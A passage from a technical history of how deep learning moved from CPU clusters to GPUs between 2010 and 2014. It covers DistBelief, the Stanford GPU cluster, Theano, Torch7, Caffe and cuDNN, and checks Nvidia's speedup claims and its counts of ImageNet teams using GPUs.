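Dean and colleagues also compared the cluster with a GPU. They trained the 42-million-weight speech network on 1.1 billion examples with CUDA on a single card and with DistBelief in several configurations. The cluster reached the same accuracy in less than a tenth of the GPU's time.

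This compared one card with a large part of a data centre. The fastest configuration used 200 copies of the network for a tenfold gain. It would have needed at least 200 machines, or 1,600 with eight machines per copy, as in the single-copy test. Dean and colleagues said they wanted the shortest time "regardless of resource requirements". For a network that fitted on one card, the cluster was an expensive way to save time, though less so for a company that already owned the machines.

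### A thousand machines and a cat

In June 2012, Google showed that DistBelief could train a network with a billion connections. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, trained the nine-layer network without labels on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 CPU cores. Five copies of the network ran on 169 machines each, using 845 of the 1,000 machines.

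The network first trained on pictures without labels, yet one of its units learned to respond to human faces. That unit could tell faces from other pictures with 81.7% accuracy, compared with 64.8% for always guessing "no face". Other units responded to cats and to human bodies. After further training with labels, the network put 15.8% of ImageNet pictures into the right one of some 20,000 categories, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best. The newspaper story *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat?* (2012) rounded this up to a near doubling.

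The result convinced people at Google that scale mattered. In *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a blog post from the week of the conference, an employee wrote that raw computation was now "the key limiting factor for machine learning", which had not been true for twenty years or more. In a footnote, the employee mentioned that Hinton had given a talk the day before about a big advance he called "dropout". AlexNet used dropout that autumn.

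Each unit in the network looked at a small patch of the picture, as in a convolutional network, but units at different positions did not share weights. Le and colleagues thought that separate weights would let the network learn to ignore more kinds of change than a shift in position. This design gave the network a billion weights, compared with AlexNet's 60 million, and was partly why it needed so many machines. Google's objection that GPU memory was too small therefore applied much less to convolutional networks, which soon became the standard design for images.

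### Three machines with GPUs

Andrew Ng, who had worked on the Stanford GPU experiments of 2009, was an author of both Google papers and of the paper that undercut them. In *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), five at Stanford and one at Nvidia, trained the same kind of network on standard parts that anyone could buy. COTS HPC stands for "commodity off-the-shelf high performance computing".

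"Deep Learning with COTS HPC Systems" (2013) described a cluster of 16 servers, each with two quad-core CPUs and four GTX 680 gaming cards with 4 GB of memory. Training a network with more than a billion weights took a couple of days on three of these servers. Training one with 11.2 billion weights took about three days on all 16. The larger network had more than 6.5 times as many weights as Google's largest and was trained on under 2% as many machines.

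The network's 11.2 billion weights take up 45 GB, which fit in memory once they were split among 64 cards with 256 GB between them. Each card handled one tile of the picture. For example, with four cards and a picture of 200 by 200 pixels, each card took a square of 100 by 100. Units near the edge of a tile also needed pixels from the next one, so each card's code specified which region it would write and which it needed to read, and the software copied any missing data from the other cards.

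These exchanges happened at every layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, and all the cards had to finish a step before any could go on. With ordinary network cables, they would have spent most of their time waiting. Coates and colleagues gave the example of a network with 250 million weights, which take up 1 GB. A GPU needs milliseconds per image to compute the gradients, but copying them to another machine over ordinary Ethernet takes at least eight seconds. The group used InfiniBand, a type of link built for supercomputers. It carries up to 56 billion bits per second and could move the same data in about a seventh of a second. Google's CPUs took much longer to process each batch, so slow links mattered less for them.

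Programming the cards well was also difficult. The group's first routine for the main matrix product ran at 300 billion operations per second on cards capable of more than a trillion. Each unit was connected to only a small patch of the input, so most entries in the weight matrix were zero, and routines for such matrices are slow. The group changed the network slightly so that blocks of 96 or more units were connected to the same patch. The cards could then compute each block as a small ordinary matrix product, which raised the speed to between 700 and 890 billion operations per second.

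Google's cluster was far more powerful in theory. If its cores had multiplied matrices as fast as those of the Core i7-960, all 16,000 would together have performed about 375 trillion operations per second. Twelve GTX 680s at the speeds Coates and colleagues measured performed about ten trillion. The two systems nevertheless took about the same number of days. The jobs differed, since the Stanford group trained its layers one after another and Google trained them all together. But the nearly fortyfold gap in computing power suggests that most of the capacity of Google's CPUs did not go to useful arithmetic, which is consistent with the 15% efficiency that Dean and colleagues measured when they split a network across 81 machines.

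Stanford's 16-server cluster must have cost more than the $20,000 that The Register (2013), citing Wired, reported. The GTX 680 sold for about $500 when it came out, so the cluster's 64 cards alone would have cost $32,000. The $20,000 probably refers to the three-server version, whose 12 cards would have cost $6,000. The same article put Google's equipment at about $1 million, which also looks low because it allows only $1,000 for each 16-core server.

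Nvidia quickly publicised the result in a 2013 press release, *Researchers Deploy GPUs to Build World's Largest Artificial Neural Network*, which said that the network modelled how the human brain learns. According to Parrish's *Nvidia GPUs Can Outperform Google Brain*, the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed in 2014 that three servers with 12 GPUs could do the work of Google's cluster for a hundredth of the cost and energy. Wired's figures imply a fiftieth of the cost. Huang also compared the cards' 18,432 "CUDA cores" with Google's 16,000 CPU cores, but a CUDA core is a single arithmetic unit, so the two totals are not comparable.

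The larger network did worse. The best unit for faces reached 88.2% accuracy with 1.8 billion weights and 86.5% with 11.2 billion, and the results for bodies and cats also got worse. Coates and colleagues wrote that networks of this size might need new algorithms. Their results gave no reason to train networks of 11 billion weights on unlabelled data, but their paper removed the main technical argument for CPU clusters by showing that GPU machines could be joined together when a network outgrew one of them.

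### When the companies bought GPUs

Google first discussed using GPUs and other special chips in its data centres in 2006, according to Kube-Dojo's *The Custom Silicon*, an online history of the company's chips. The idea did not seem compelling then, which was reasonable at a time when GPUs gave Microsoft's researchers only a small gain over tuned CPU code.

By 2011 the speeds had changed, and the objections to GPUs were mostly about running a data centre. A company with many thousands of nearly identical servers can replace a broken one with any other and move work freely between them. Adding GPUs means stocking different parts, finding programmers who can use them, and dealing with heat and power problems. Coates and colleagues used only four cards per server because somewhere between four and eight the host machine could no longer handle the power, cooling and data traffic. Their program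 also lacked DistBelief's tolerance for failures because every card had to take part in every step.

Uniform servers helped Google run its existing services, but much of their advantage mattered less for training once a few GPU machines could replace a thousand CPU servers. A training run that stops when any one of 16 servers fails will be interrupted much less often than one that depends on 1,000, and building 16 unusual machines is cheaper than filling a data centre with them.

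The AlexNet team also brought its experience to Google. Hinton joined in 2013, and Krizhevsky and Sutskever worked there too, according to the podcast Acquired's *Google* (2025). The best-known purchase in Google's move to GPUs was $130 million of Nvidia GPUs in spring 2014, according to a listener's notes on the episode, *[Acquired] Google* (2025). The notes put this at 3.25% of Nvidia's revenue, which implies annual revenue of $4 billion, consistent with the roughly $4.1 billion Nvidia reported for the year to January 2014. That doesn't confirm the order itself, and the $130 million is a second-hand figure given eleven years later.

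If the date is right, Google made its large purchase about 18 months after AlexNet's win and five years after the Stanford GPU experiments. Google's researchers had used individual GPUs well before then, at least for the speech network that Dean and colleagues timed, so the 2014 purchase was a change in scale.

By then, demand for speech recognition had also weakened the case for CPUs. Gartenberg (2024), writing for Google's cloud business, reports that Dean had roughly calculated how much computing it would take if hundreds of millions of people talked to Google for three minutes a day, and that the company's AI was going to need more than its infrastructure could supply. Three minutes a day from 100 million people is 18 billion seconds of speech. The CPUs that Vanhoucke and colleagues timed in 2011 took 0.21 seconds to process each second of speech, so about 44,000 of them would have to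 run around the clock, with no spare capacity for busy hours.

Google designed its own chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), to meet this demand. Slides by Jouppi, one of its chip designers, date the start of the project to late 2013. The first TPU could run trained networks but not train them. By late 2014 the team had realised that training capacity was limiting how many new networks it could produce, but people thought a training chip would be too complicated to build, so GPUs were the obvious choice for training.

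Google soon replaced DistBelief as deep learning moved to GPUs. The blog review *Google DistBelief paper* (2017) points out that DistBelief did not support training across many GPUs and that newer systems had long overtaken it, though parameter servers, one of its ideas, were still widely used. Its successor, TensorFlow, which Google released publicly in November 2015, used GPUs both to train networks and to run them.

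Facebook had no comparable CPU system for neural networks. It was using GPUs by February 2015, when *The Hot Yet Little-Known Trend That'll Supercharge AI* (2015) reported that Yann LeCun, who led its AI research, was not "writing off the CPU entirely". That December it presented Big Sur, a server designed for training networks on Nvidia's Tesla M40 cards. The Next Platform noted that most companies with similarly large data centres were already using GPUs for training. Designing a server around the cards also dealt with the problem of uniformity, because a company could order many identical GPU machines and maintain them like any others.

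The dates for Microsoft and Baidu are less certain. In a blog post about TensorFlow's release, NVIDIA named both, along with Facebook, as companies adopting its GPUs for deep learning. But NVIDIA was selling the GPUs, and its post gives neither quantities nor starting dates. Microsoft's researchers had already been using GPUs for years. In 2012, Dean and colleagues cited Microsoft's work on speech as an example of GPU training, and Steinkraus, Buck and Simard had tried it at Microsoft nearly a decade earlier. Individual researchers at both Microsoft and Google had GPUs long before their companies built data centres to hold them.

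## 2010 to 2014: Theano, Torch, Caffe and cuDNN

In early 2011, a graduate student who wanted to train a convolutional network on a GPU usually had to write the CUDA code alone, while Google and Microsoft could pay engineers to do it. By the end of 2014, a student could describe the network in a text file and choose the GPU with one setting. Most of the software that made this possible came from universities. Nvidia released its own neural network library, cuDNN, only in September 2014.

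### What a user had to write in 2011

Cireşan and colleagues in Lugano wrote in 2011 that optimising CUDA code by hand was "very time-consuming and error prone". They relied on the new cards' cache to avoid some of this work, but they still padded the rows of their tables to multiples of 32 numbers so that the card could fetch neighbouring numbers together, computed repeated expressions in advance, and wrote out short loops in full.

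The group also had to check the program. The usual test of a gradient is to change one weight slightly and see whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. The 32-bit numbers used on the GPU were not precise enough for this, so the group wrote a more precise version for the CPU and tested that one. They then trained the same network on both chips from the same starting weights and compared the results after several passes through the data.

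Some programmers found CUDA easier. Collobert, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet (2011), in *Torch7*, reported that writing it "turned out to be simpler than expected". They thought a programmer needed to understand only how threads use shared memory, how to group reads from the card's main memory, and how to divide work into blocks and threads. Their convolution routine ran at about 200 billion operations per second on a GTX 580, an eighth of the card's peak. Krizhevsky's whole training run for AlexNet averaged about a third of peak on the same model of card. A good programmer could thus get a routine working fairly quickly, but making it two or three times faster was harder.

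### Theano: from a formula to CUDA

Researchers at the University of Montreal had been developing Theano since January 2008, and Bergstra, Breuleux and colleagues (2010), in *Theano*, presented it to scientific programmers. Theano is a compiler, a program that translates what the user writes into code that a chip can run. The user writes formulas in Python, a popular programming language, and never touches CUDA. The process has five steps:

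1. The user declares the inputs, labels and weights as symbols, and writes the network's output and loss as formulas.
2. One command works backwards through the formulas and derives the gradient of the loss for every weight, so the user does not have to write a backward pass.
3. Theano merges duplicate calculations and replaces risky ones. For example, log(1 + eˣ) overflows when x is large, so Theano returns x instead.
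4. If any input or output of an operation is on the GPU, Theano substitutes the GPU version of that operation. Weights stored as 32-bit numbers go to the GPU by default, and the operations that use them follow.
5. Theano writes C++ or CUDA code for the result, compiles it, and returns an ordinary Python function.

The same formulas therefore ran on either chip. About 90% of Theano's operations on 32-bit arrays had a GPU version in 2010.

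Theano wrote different CUDA code for different sizes and layouts of data, which made a large difference to speed on a GPU. Bergstra and colleagues found that even for summing the rows of a matrix, a naive routine could be ten or more times slower than the best one. In their tests, GPUmat, a tool that moves Matlab programs to the GPU, made a network only 1.4 times as fast, compared with 5.8 times for Theano.

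That test network had 784 inputs, 500 hidden units and 10 outputs, and the group trained it on batches of 60 examples. The 5.8-fold speedup compares a GTX 285 with one core of a 3.16 GHz dual-core Intel chip running Intel's Math Kernel Library. For a convolutional network the speedup was 4.9-fold. But the CPU's second core was idle, and the CPU used 64-bit numbers, which roughly halved its speed, while the GPU used 32-bit numbers. Correcting for both would reduce the GPU's advantage on the small network to about 1.5 times. The paper's highest figure, 44 times, compares Theano on the GPU with Torch 5 on the CPU. The designer of Torch 5 had told the group that he built it for flexibility, not speed.

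These were modest gains for a small network, but a Theano user got them with almost no extra work. In 2005 and 2006, a researcher had to rewrite a whole program to get a similar advantage.

### Torch7: moving an array to the card

Torch7, the successor to Torch 5, is a library for Lua, a small scripting language popular with game programmers. Its basic object is the tensor, an array of numbers with any number of dimensions. Adding ":cuda()" to a tensor's name copies the tensor to the graphics card, and the usual operations on that copy then run there. Users built a network by stacking ready-made modules, such as a fully connected layer followed by a tanh function. Each module came with its own forward and backward code, so Torch7 did not need a compiler.

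Collobert and colleagues had also tuned their CPU code to use vector instructions and several cores. They compared a four-core Core i7 950 with a GTX 460, a mid-range card, and found that only the largest networks ran faster on the GPU than on all four cores. Their GPU convolutions could not yet process images in batches, so the comparison somewhat favored the CPU.

They also found Torch7 faster than Theano in most of the tests. A year later, Bastien, Lamblin and colleagues (2012) of the Montreal group responded in *Theano*, rerunning the tests for fully connected networks on a GTX 480. They reported that Theano was as fast as Torch7 or faster with batches of 10 or 60 examples, but that Torch7 was still faster on the GPU when examples were processed one at a time. Part of Theano's improvement came from letting the CPU do other work while the GPU was computing, instead of making it wait as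 earlier versions had.

Bastien and colleagues listed Google and Yahoo among the companies that used Theano, and NEC as a user of Torch7. They admitted that Theano's error messages were not always informative, because the user defines, compiles and runs a formula in separate stages. They also wrote that they had concentrated on the GPU and put little effort into using several CPU cores. Later comparisons between CPUs and GPUs suffered from the same lack of work on multicore CPU code.

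### Caffe: one text file and one switch

Unlike Theano and Torch7, Krizhevsky's cuda-convnet did not require users to program. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was the industry standard for the first years of the deep learning boom. But it ran only on GPUs, and its development had stopped by 2014.

Yangqing Jia, a graduate student at Berkeley, released Caffe in late 2013. Its predecessor at Berkeley, DeCAF, ran only on CPUs. Jia, Shelhamer and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Caffe* that reproducing a published network could take a researcher or engineer months. Some groups released their trained weights, but few packages could run the best networks without further work, and those that could were often slow.

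A Caffe user lists the network's layers in a text file, with the size and number of filters for each. The file does not specify the hardware. Each type of layer has one routine for the CPU and another for the GPU, and a single switch selects which set to use. The developers wrote tests to confirm that the two routines give the same results. Caffe copies data between CPU and GPU memory when necessary, so the user does not have to manage transfers over the slow link between them.

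Caffe also came with trained networks, including a version of AlexNet. A researcher with a few thousand photographs of birds, for example, could start from those weights and continue training on the photographs. This reduced the computing needed as well as the programming. Someone without a GPU could run a trained network in CPU mode.

Jia and colleagues reported that Caffe could classify over 40 million images a day on one Tesla K40 or Titan, two of Nvidia's fastest cards. Training was slower, taking 26.5 seconds for 5,120 images on a K40 and 36.0 seconds on the slightly older K20, according to the project's documentation page *Performance and Hardware Configuration*. At those rates, AlexNet's 90 passes through the contest images would take a little under seven days on the K40 and a little over nine on the K20.

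### cuda-convnet2: several cards at once

Krizhevsky, by then at Google, released *cuda-convnet2* in July 2014. According to the project page, its major features are faster training on Nvidia's newer Kepler cards and support for several GPUs, but its code is less polished.

GPUs can divide training in the two ways that Google's DistBelief had used on CPUs: data parallelism (copies of the network, which exchange gradients) and model parallelism (one split network, whose parts exchange the units' values). Krizhevsky (2014), in *One weird trick for parallelizing convolutional neural networks*, proposed using both in one network:

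- Convolutional layers, which do most of the computation, suit data parallelism because they have few weights and so few gradients to exchange.
- Fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights, suit model parallelism because they have few units and so few values to exchange.

Each card runs its own batch of 128 images through the convolutional layers. The cards then take turns sending their results to all the others, and together they compute the fully connected layers one batch at a time. While they compute one batch, they transfer the results for the next.

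| K20 cards | Training time, hours | Speedup | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1 | 1 | 42.3% |
| 2 | 50.2 | 1.95 | 42.6% |
| 4 | 26.2 | 3.74 | 42.6% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 6.25 | 43.3% |

Top-1 error is the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong. It rose with more cards because the network updated its weights less often, after every 1,024 images instead of every 128. Updating the fully connected layers after every 128 images lowered the error on eight cards to 42.9% and added only about 15 minutes. Another group had used the same kind of parallelism in every layer and reported a speedup of 2.2 on four cards.

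The network in these tests was a close variant of AlexNet, which had taken five to six days to train on two GTX 580s in 2012. One K20 now trained it in four days, while Caffe needed about nine on a K20. Yet by 2015 Caffe was the most popular open-source system for convolutional networks, according to *Caffe con Troll* (Hadjis, Abuzaid and colleagues, 2015), so many users evidently preferred a convenient program to a faster one.

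### What cuDNN computes

NVIDIA announced cuDNN in September 2014 in *Accelerate Machine Learning with the cuDNN Deep Neural Network Library*. The library contains tuned GPU routines for the forward and backward passes of the operations that take up most of the time in a convolutional network: convolution, pooling, the sigmoid, ReLU and tanh functions commonly applied after a layer, and softmax, which turns the last layer's outputs into probabilities. NVIDIA aimed the library at framework developers and expected most researchers to use it through a framework.

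Nvidia had offered CUBLAS, its matrix library, since 2007, and programmers could turn a convolution into a matrix product. Chetlur, Woolley and colleagues (2014), in *cuDNN*, explained why that was not enough. For a filter that moves one pixel at a time, a convolutional layer computes

O[n, k, p, q] = Σ_c Σ_r Σ_s F[k, c, r, s] · D[n, c, p + r, q + s]

where D holds the input images and F the filters. The output O has a value for every image n, filter k and position (p, q). Each value is a sum over the input maps c and over the rows r and columns s of the filter. A plain program needs seven nested loops for this. Eleven numbers describe the job: the size of the batch, the numbers of input and output maps, the height and width of the images and of the filters, the step size in each direction, and the width of the border in each direction.

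A programmer can write direct routines for particular combinations of these numbers, as Krizhevsky did in cuda-convnet2. Chetlur and colleagues found that his code was fast for large batches but slow for batches of 64 images or fewer. Direct routines also need rewriting when the chip changes. Another method, the Fourier transform, reduces the arithmetic for large filters but takes a lot of memory and works badly when filters move several pixels at a time.

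The matrix method works for all the combinations, but it stores every patch separately, so an input number can appear as many times as the filter has pixels. One of Nvidia's test layers takes 128 images, each with 96 maps of 64 by 64 numbers, and applies 9 by 9 filters. The input takes up about 200 MB. The expanded matrix would have 7,776 rows and about 400,000 columns and take up 12.5 GB, more than all the memory on a K40.

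Caffe avoided this by expanding one image at a time, which needs less than 100 MB for the same layer. But that meant many small matrix products instead of one large one, and small products leave much of a GPU idle.

Nvidia's engineers kept the matrix method but avoided storing the expanded matrix in the card's main memory. A matrix library already cuts its matrices into tiles, loads each tile into the chip's small on-chip memory, and multiplies it while the next tile is loading. For each tile, cuDNN works out which numbers of the original input belong in it and loads those directly, so the expanded matrix exists only in pieces on the chip. Finding the addresses takes some extra arithmetic.

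On the test layers, cuDNN reached 23% to 35% of peak speed on a K40. The same routines reached 30% to 51% on the newer GTX 980 without retuning. cuDNN ran at 0.8 to 2.25 times the speed of cuda-convnet2, depending on batch size, and did best on small batches.

Inside Caffe, cuDNN made training 1.36 times as fast on a K40. The published table lists the times for 200 batches as 290,106 seconds without cuDNN and 213,431 with it, but these must be milliseconds, since 290,106 seconds is more than three days. Caffe's own timings are consistent with this, falling from 26.5 to 19.2 seconds for 20 batches on the K40, with similar gains on the Titan and the GTX 770. Users enabled cuDNN by setting one option when installing Caffe, and layers it did not cover kept using the old code. Baidu, where the paper's co-author Bryan Catanzaro was a researcher, measured an average gain of 30% on convolutional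 layers in its internal framework.

### Ten times which CPU?

In its announcement, Nvidia claimed a speedup of "more than 10X" for training Caffe's version of AlexNet on a K40 instead of "an Intel IvyBridge CPU", but did not give the Intel chip's model or number of cores. The press text carried in insideHPC's *NVIDIA "Drop-In" Software Simplifies Acceleration of Deep Learning Applications* gave the speedup as "up to 10x".

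Jia thought the claim was exaggerated. In a post quoted in InfoQ's *Nvidia Introduces cuDNN, a CUDA-based library for Deep Neural Networks*, he wrote that Nvidia had used Caffe's standard CPU code, which did not seem to use the CPU's full power. He agreed that GPUs were faster and more cost-effective, but added that "CPU is not that bad".

Hadjis and colleagues found that Caffe trained on a rented server with an eight-core Intel CPU at 0.12 times its speed on a rented GPU. The reason was again that Caffe processed convolutions one image at a time, which produced matrices so thin that multiplying them took four times as long on eight cores as on one. After the group rewrote Caffe to process whole batches, eight cores reached 0.53 times the GPU's speed, and sixteen cores were slightly faster than the GPU.

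The rented GPU took 2.75 seconds for a batch of 256 images, whereas a K40 with cuDNN took 0.96. By that measure, a K40 was about five times as fast as the eight-core server with the rewritten program and about three times as fast as the 16-core one. In 2010, Intel's engineers had found that a GPU was about three to four times as fast as a CPU for such work.

In 2015 NVIDIA announced a second version of cuDNN and claimed it was nearly 20 times as fast as a 16-core Intel chip, again running Caffe's standard CPU code. Hadjis and colleagues had made that code about six times as fast on 16 cores, which would reduce cuDNN's advantage to about three times.

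Most people who used Caffe on a CPU ran the standard code, so for them the tenfold gain from a GPU was real. Framework developers had widened the gap by tuning the GPU routines and leaving the CPU ones alone. Hadjis and colleagues cite a 2014 claim from Microsoft's Project Adam that CPUs could be more cost-effective, but they found that even with the rewritten program, a training run cost 2.6 times as much on a rented CPU server as on a rented GPU. Among the large cloud companies, though, only Amazon rented out GPUs in early 2015, so customers of Microsoft's and Google's clouds had to use CPUs.

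### The same network in 2011, 2013 and 2014

The change is easiest to see in a single task, such as training a small convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

In early 2011, before cuda-convnet came out, a researcher who wanted control over the network's design worked roughly as the Lugano group did, writing CUDA routines for the forward pass, backward pass and weight update of every type of layer, tuning how they read memory, and then writing a CPU version to check them against. A new generation of cards could make parts of this work obsolete.

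In early 2013 a researcher could use cuda-convnet. FastML's *Object recognition in images with cuda-convnet*, an undated blog post, describes running it on a laptop with a GeForce GT 650M. The blogger wrote no CUDA, only a short Python script to convert the photographs into batch files, and took the network's definition and training settings from the project's own example. A batch of 10,000 images took about 13 seconds, and the network finished with an error rate of 12.6%. Getting predictions for new images was awkward because it was "under-documented" and required functions copied from another user's code.

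In late 2014, a researcher would install Caffe with cuDNN enabled, load photographs into a database, list the network's layers in one text file, and set the length of the training run in another. One more setting selected the GPU. The same files also worked on a CPU or a later Nvidia card.

The largest saving in programming came between 2011 and 2013, when users no longer had to write CUDA. Caffe and cuDNN saved less programming, but they made it practical to keep using one set of files as the network, data and GPU changed.

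### Did Nvidia's software cause the move?

| Date | Software | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CUDA and CUBLAS | Nvidia |
| 2010 | Theano | University of Montreal |
| June 2011 | cuda-convnet | Krizhevsky, Toronto |
| 2011 | Torch7 | Idiap, NEC and New York University |
| Late 2013 | Caffe | Berkeley |
| July 2014 | cuda-convnet2 | Krizhevsky, Google |
| September 2014 | cuDNN | Nvidia |

cuDNN came too late to cause the spread of GPUs among image researchers. In the post that announced it, Nvidia estimated that at least 90% of the teams in that year's ImageNet contest had already used GPUs. CUDA and CUBLAS have a much better claim, because every tool in the table depends on CUDA. But they had been available for five years when AlexNet won, so they made the move possible without setting its date.

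Nvidia said in its announcement that it had created cuDNN because neural networks were growing in importance. Yann LeCun wrote, in a post quoted by InfoQ, that he and others had been talking to Nvidia about convolutional networks for some time. Some users found the first version slower than their existing code. Jonathan Tompson, a doctoral student at New York University, reported that it ran "quite a bit slower" than his Torch7 code on large images. Eugenio Culurciello, who had founded a deep learning company, preferred cuda-convnet2 and Theano's Fourier-transform code.

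There is a better case that cuDNN helped keep researchers on Nvidia's chips. By 2015 Caffe, Theano and Torch had all adopted it, and its second version trained large networks 80% faster than Caffe's own GPU code. Framework developers could leave the tuning to Nvidia, whose engineers knew the chips best and updated the library for each new one. Another chip maker would have had to write an equally good library and persuade every framework to support it. But the frameworks' own CUDA code had already tied their users to Nvidia, so cuDNN strengthened a lock-in that university researchers had mostly created.

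### OpenCL and AMD

Programmers who wanted to use other makers' cards could write in OpenCL, an open standard that works on chips from several companies, including AMD and Nvidia. None of the tools in the table used it, so an AMD owner had to port a framework or rely on someone else's port.

In *convnet-benchmarks*, the GitHub user soumith (2014) began timing all the public programs for convolutional networks in July 2014. In later results, two OpenCL ports took 963 and 1,442 milliseconds for a job that took 324 to 342 milliseconds with the frameworks' own CUDA code and 231 with the second version of cuDNN. Since cuDNN runs only on Nvidia's cards, these figures compare software and do not show how fast AMD's chips were. The ports took about three to four times as long as the CUDA code they replaced, though a good OpenCL library might have closed much of the gap.

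AMD's hardware was not obviously its problem, since the blogger mrb had calculated in 2010 that its cards were good value. Shaders and Buck's Brook had also worked on cards from both Nvidia and ATI, the company AMD later bought. Neural-network code became less portable after CUDA replaced these tools, because the researchers who wrote the frameworks owned Nvidia cards and built on Nvidia's libraries. Nvidia also gave cards to the Berkeley group that developed Caffe. Researchers who chose a cheaper AMD card would have had to give up the programs, example networks and trained weights that their colleagues were sharing.

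## 2012 to 2014: how many teams used GPUs

When Nvidia released cuDNN in September 2014, nearly every team in that year's ImageNet contest was already using GPUs. The best available figures on how fast this happened come from *Deep Learning with GPUs*, a set of Nvidia slides in which Milakov plotted the share of teams that used GPUs next to the winning top-5 error.

| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
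|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams using GPUs, Nvidia's figures | not given | not given | 15% | 83% | 95% |
| Winning top-5 error, Nvidia's figures | 28% | 26% | 15% | 11% | 7% |
| Winning top-5 error, supplied images only | 28.2% | 25.8% | 16.4% | 11.7% | 6.7% |

The two rows of errors differ because the winners of 2012 and 2013 got their best results by training on extra images.

Milakov does not explain how Nvidia counted the teams. A later slide deck from NVIDIA repeats the chart. The company sold the cards, so it had an interest in a high number. It had also lent GPUs to contestants, writing in a blog post about the next contest that it had provided hardware to teams in need of GPUs for the past two years (NVIDIA, 2015). On 15 July 2014, a month before that year's deadline, the organisers announced Nvidia's offer of computing, according to ImageNet. The loans would have raised the share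 of teams with GPUs, though they would also have helped Nvidia to know which teams were using them.

### Whether the percentages match whole numbers of teams

The contest was small enough to check Nvidia's figures against the lists of teams.

| Year | Teams | Nvidia's figure | Nearest whole number of teams | Teams that used a deep network | Teams that mentioned GPUs or CUDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
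| 2012 | 7 | 15% | 1 (14.3%) | 1 | 1 |
| 2013 | 24 | 83% | 20 (83.3%) | 18 to 21 | 7 of the first 14 in alphabetical order |
| 2014 | 36 | 95% | 34 (94.4%) | 35 | 6 |

The 2013 figure fits exactly, but the 2012 figure is slightly off. ImageNet's 2012 results page lists seven teams, and only Toronto's description mentions GPUs, which gives 14.3%. One of the seven entered only a side task, identifying dog breeds, which Russakovsky and colleagues leave out of their history of the contest. Without that team, the share is one in six, or 16.7%. Counting entries instead of teams gives four out of 29, or 13.8%.

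For 2014, no whole number of teams out of 36 gives 95%. Nvidia may have rounded 94.4% up or counted a different group, such as 19 out of 20 teams that answered a question. The 2015 blog post has a similar chart, but its caption describes the bars as the number of entries using GPUs, so the company does not seem to have been careful about what it was counting. An error of one or two teams would not change the general picture in 2013 or 2014, but it would matter much more in 2012, when a single team made up the whole GPU share.

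### What the teams wrote about their methods

In 2013, at least 18 of the 24 teams used a convolutional network in at least one entry, according to ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* and the organisers' history. Three more probably or possibly did, judging by their short comments, which mention dropout, pooling or features from someone else's image classifier. The remaining three used other methods, such as the Fisher vectors used by the University of Tokyo, which had come second with that method in 2012.

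Of the first 14 teams in alphabetical order, 11 clearly used a convolutional network, and six of those mentioned a GPU. IBM's team and Clarifai, the start-up that won the classification task, each trained networks for ten days on a single GPU. A joint team from Orange and a Beijing university trained for a week on one GPU.

The seventh team to mention GPUs, from the University of California, Los Angeles, used CUDA to speed up a detector with no neural network. A Taiwanese team used GPUs only to run an already trained network. Nvidia could reasonably count both as using GPUs, but neither trained a neural network on them.

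Berkeley's 2013 entry used DeCAF, the CPU-only predecessor of Caffe, so it may have been a deep network trained without a GPU. Not every team with a convolutional network necessarily trained it on a GPU.

On the 2014 ImageNet results page, 35 of the 36 teams described convolutional networks, and the other used an older method. Only six teams mentioned GPUs or cuda-convnet, a much smaller fraction than in 2013, probably because GPUs had become too common to mention in a short description.

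The teams that mentioned their hardware had used a lot of computing. Oxford's team trained each of its networks for two to three weeks on four Titan cards. Andrew Howard, a consultant who worked alone and came fourth in classification, spent more than six weeks training his base network on one Titan. Hadjis and colleagues' measurements suggest that an eight-core CPU server has about a fifth of the speed of a similar card, so the same training would have taken seven months or more on such a server. According to Nvidia's post, teams had roughly three months between the release of the data and the deadline. The contest therefore gave teams a stronger reason to use GPUs than ordinary research did, and the share of teams using them was probably higher than in computer vision as a whole.

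### Nvidia's other statements about 2014

In the paper that introduced cuDNN, Chetlur and colleagues, most of them at Nvidia, wrote only that "the majority of entries" in 2014 used GPUs for deep networks. In its announcement of the library, Nvidia estimated that at least 90% of teams did. Both statements are consistent with the 95% figure. But if Nvidia had an exact count, it would have had good reason to print it in the paper, so the 95% may also have been an estimate.

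Nvidia's list of GPU users wrongly includes Google's team, which won the classification task in 2014. Google's paper says the team trained its 22-layer network on CPUs with DistBelief, and estimated that a few high-end GPUs could have trained it within a week. The 2015 post says the team did train it that way. The 7% error, the last and lowest on Nvidia's chart, therefore came from a network trained on a CPU cluster.

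If Google and Isfahan were the only teams without GPUs in 2014, 34 of the 36 teams used them. That is the whole number of teams closest to Nvidia's figure, but the match is probably a coincidence, because Nvidia believed that Google had used GPUs.

Nvidia's chart also omits an earlier GPU user. Russakovsky and colleagues record that the University of Amsterdam won the contest's first object-localization task in 2011 with a support vector machine trained on a GPU. Only four teams took part that year, so at least 25% of teams used GPUs, a higher share than in 2012. No team used a GPU for neural networks until Toronto entered.

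### How fast the share rose

Forecasters often describe the spread of a technology with a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. The share p of users at time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the time when the share reaches a half and k sets how steep the curve is. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the logarithm of the odds turns the S into a straight line:

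ln(p / (1 − p)) = k(t − t₀)

The log-odds of the share of teams using GPUs rose from −1.73 (a 15% share) to 1.59 (83%) in the first year and to 2.94 (95%) in the second. These rises of 3.3 and 1.4 average 2.34 a year. Going from 10% to 90% requires a rise of 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, which would take about 1.9 years at that average rate.

This figure is rough, because with so few teams it depends on small decisions about the count.

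| Assumption | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's percentages, contests one year apart | 1.9 |
| Nvidia's percentages, actual dates of the results | 1.7 |
| One team of 7 in 2012, 35 of 36 in 2014 | 1.6 |
| One team of 7 in 2012, 33 of 36 in 2014 | 2.1 |
| Two teams of 7 in 2012, 34 of 36 in 2014 | 2.3 |

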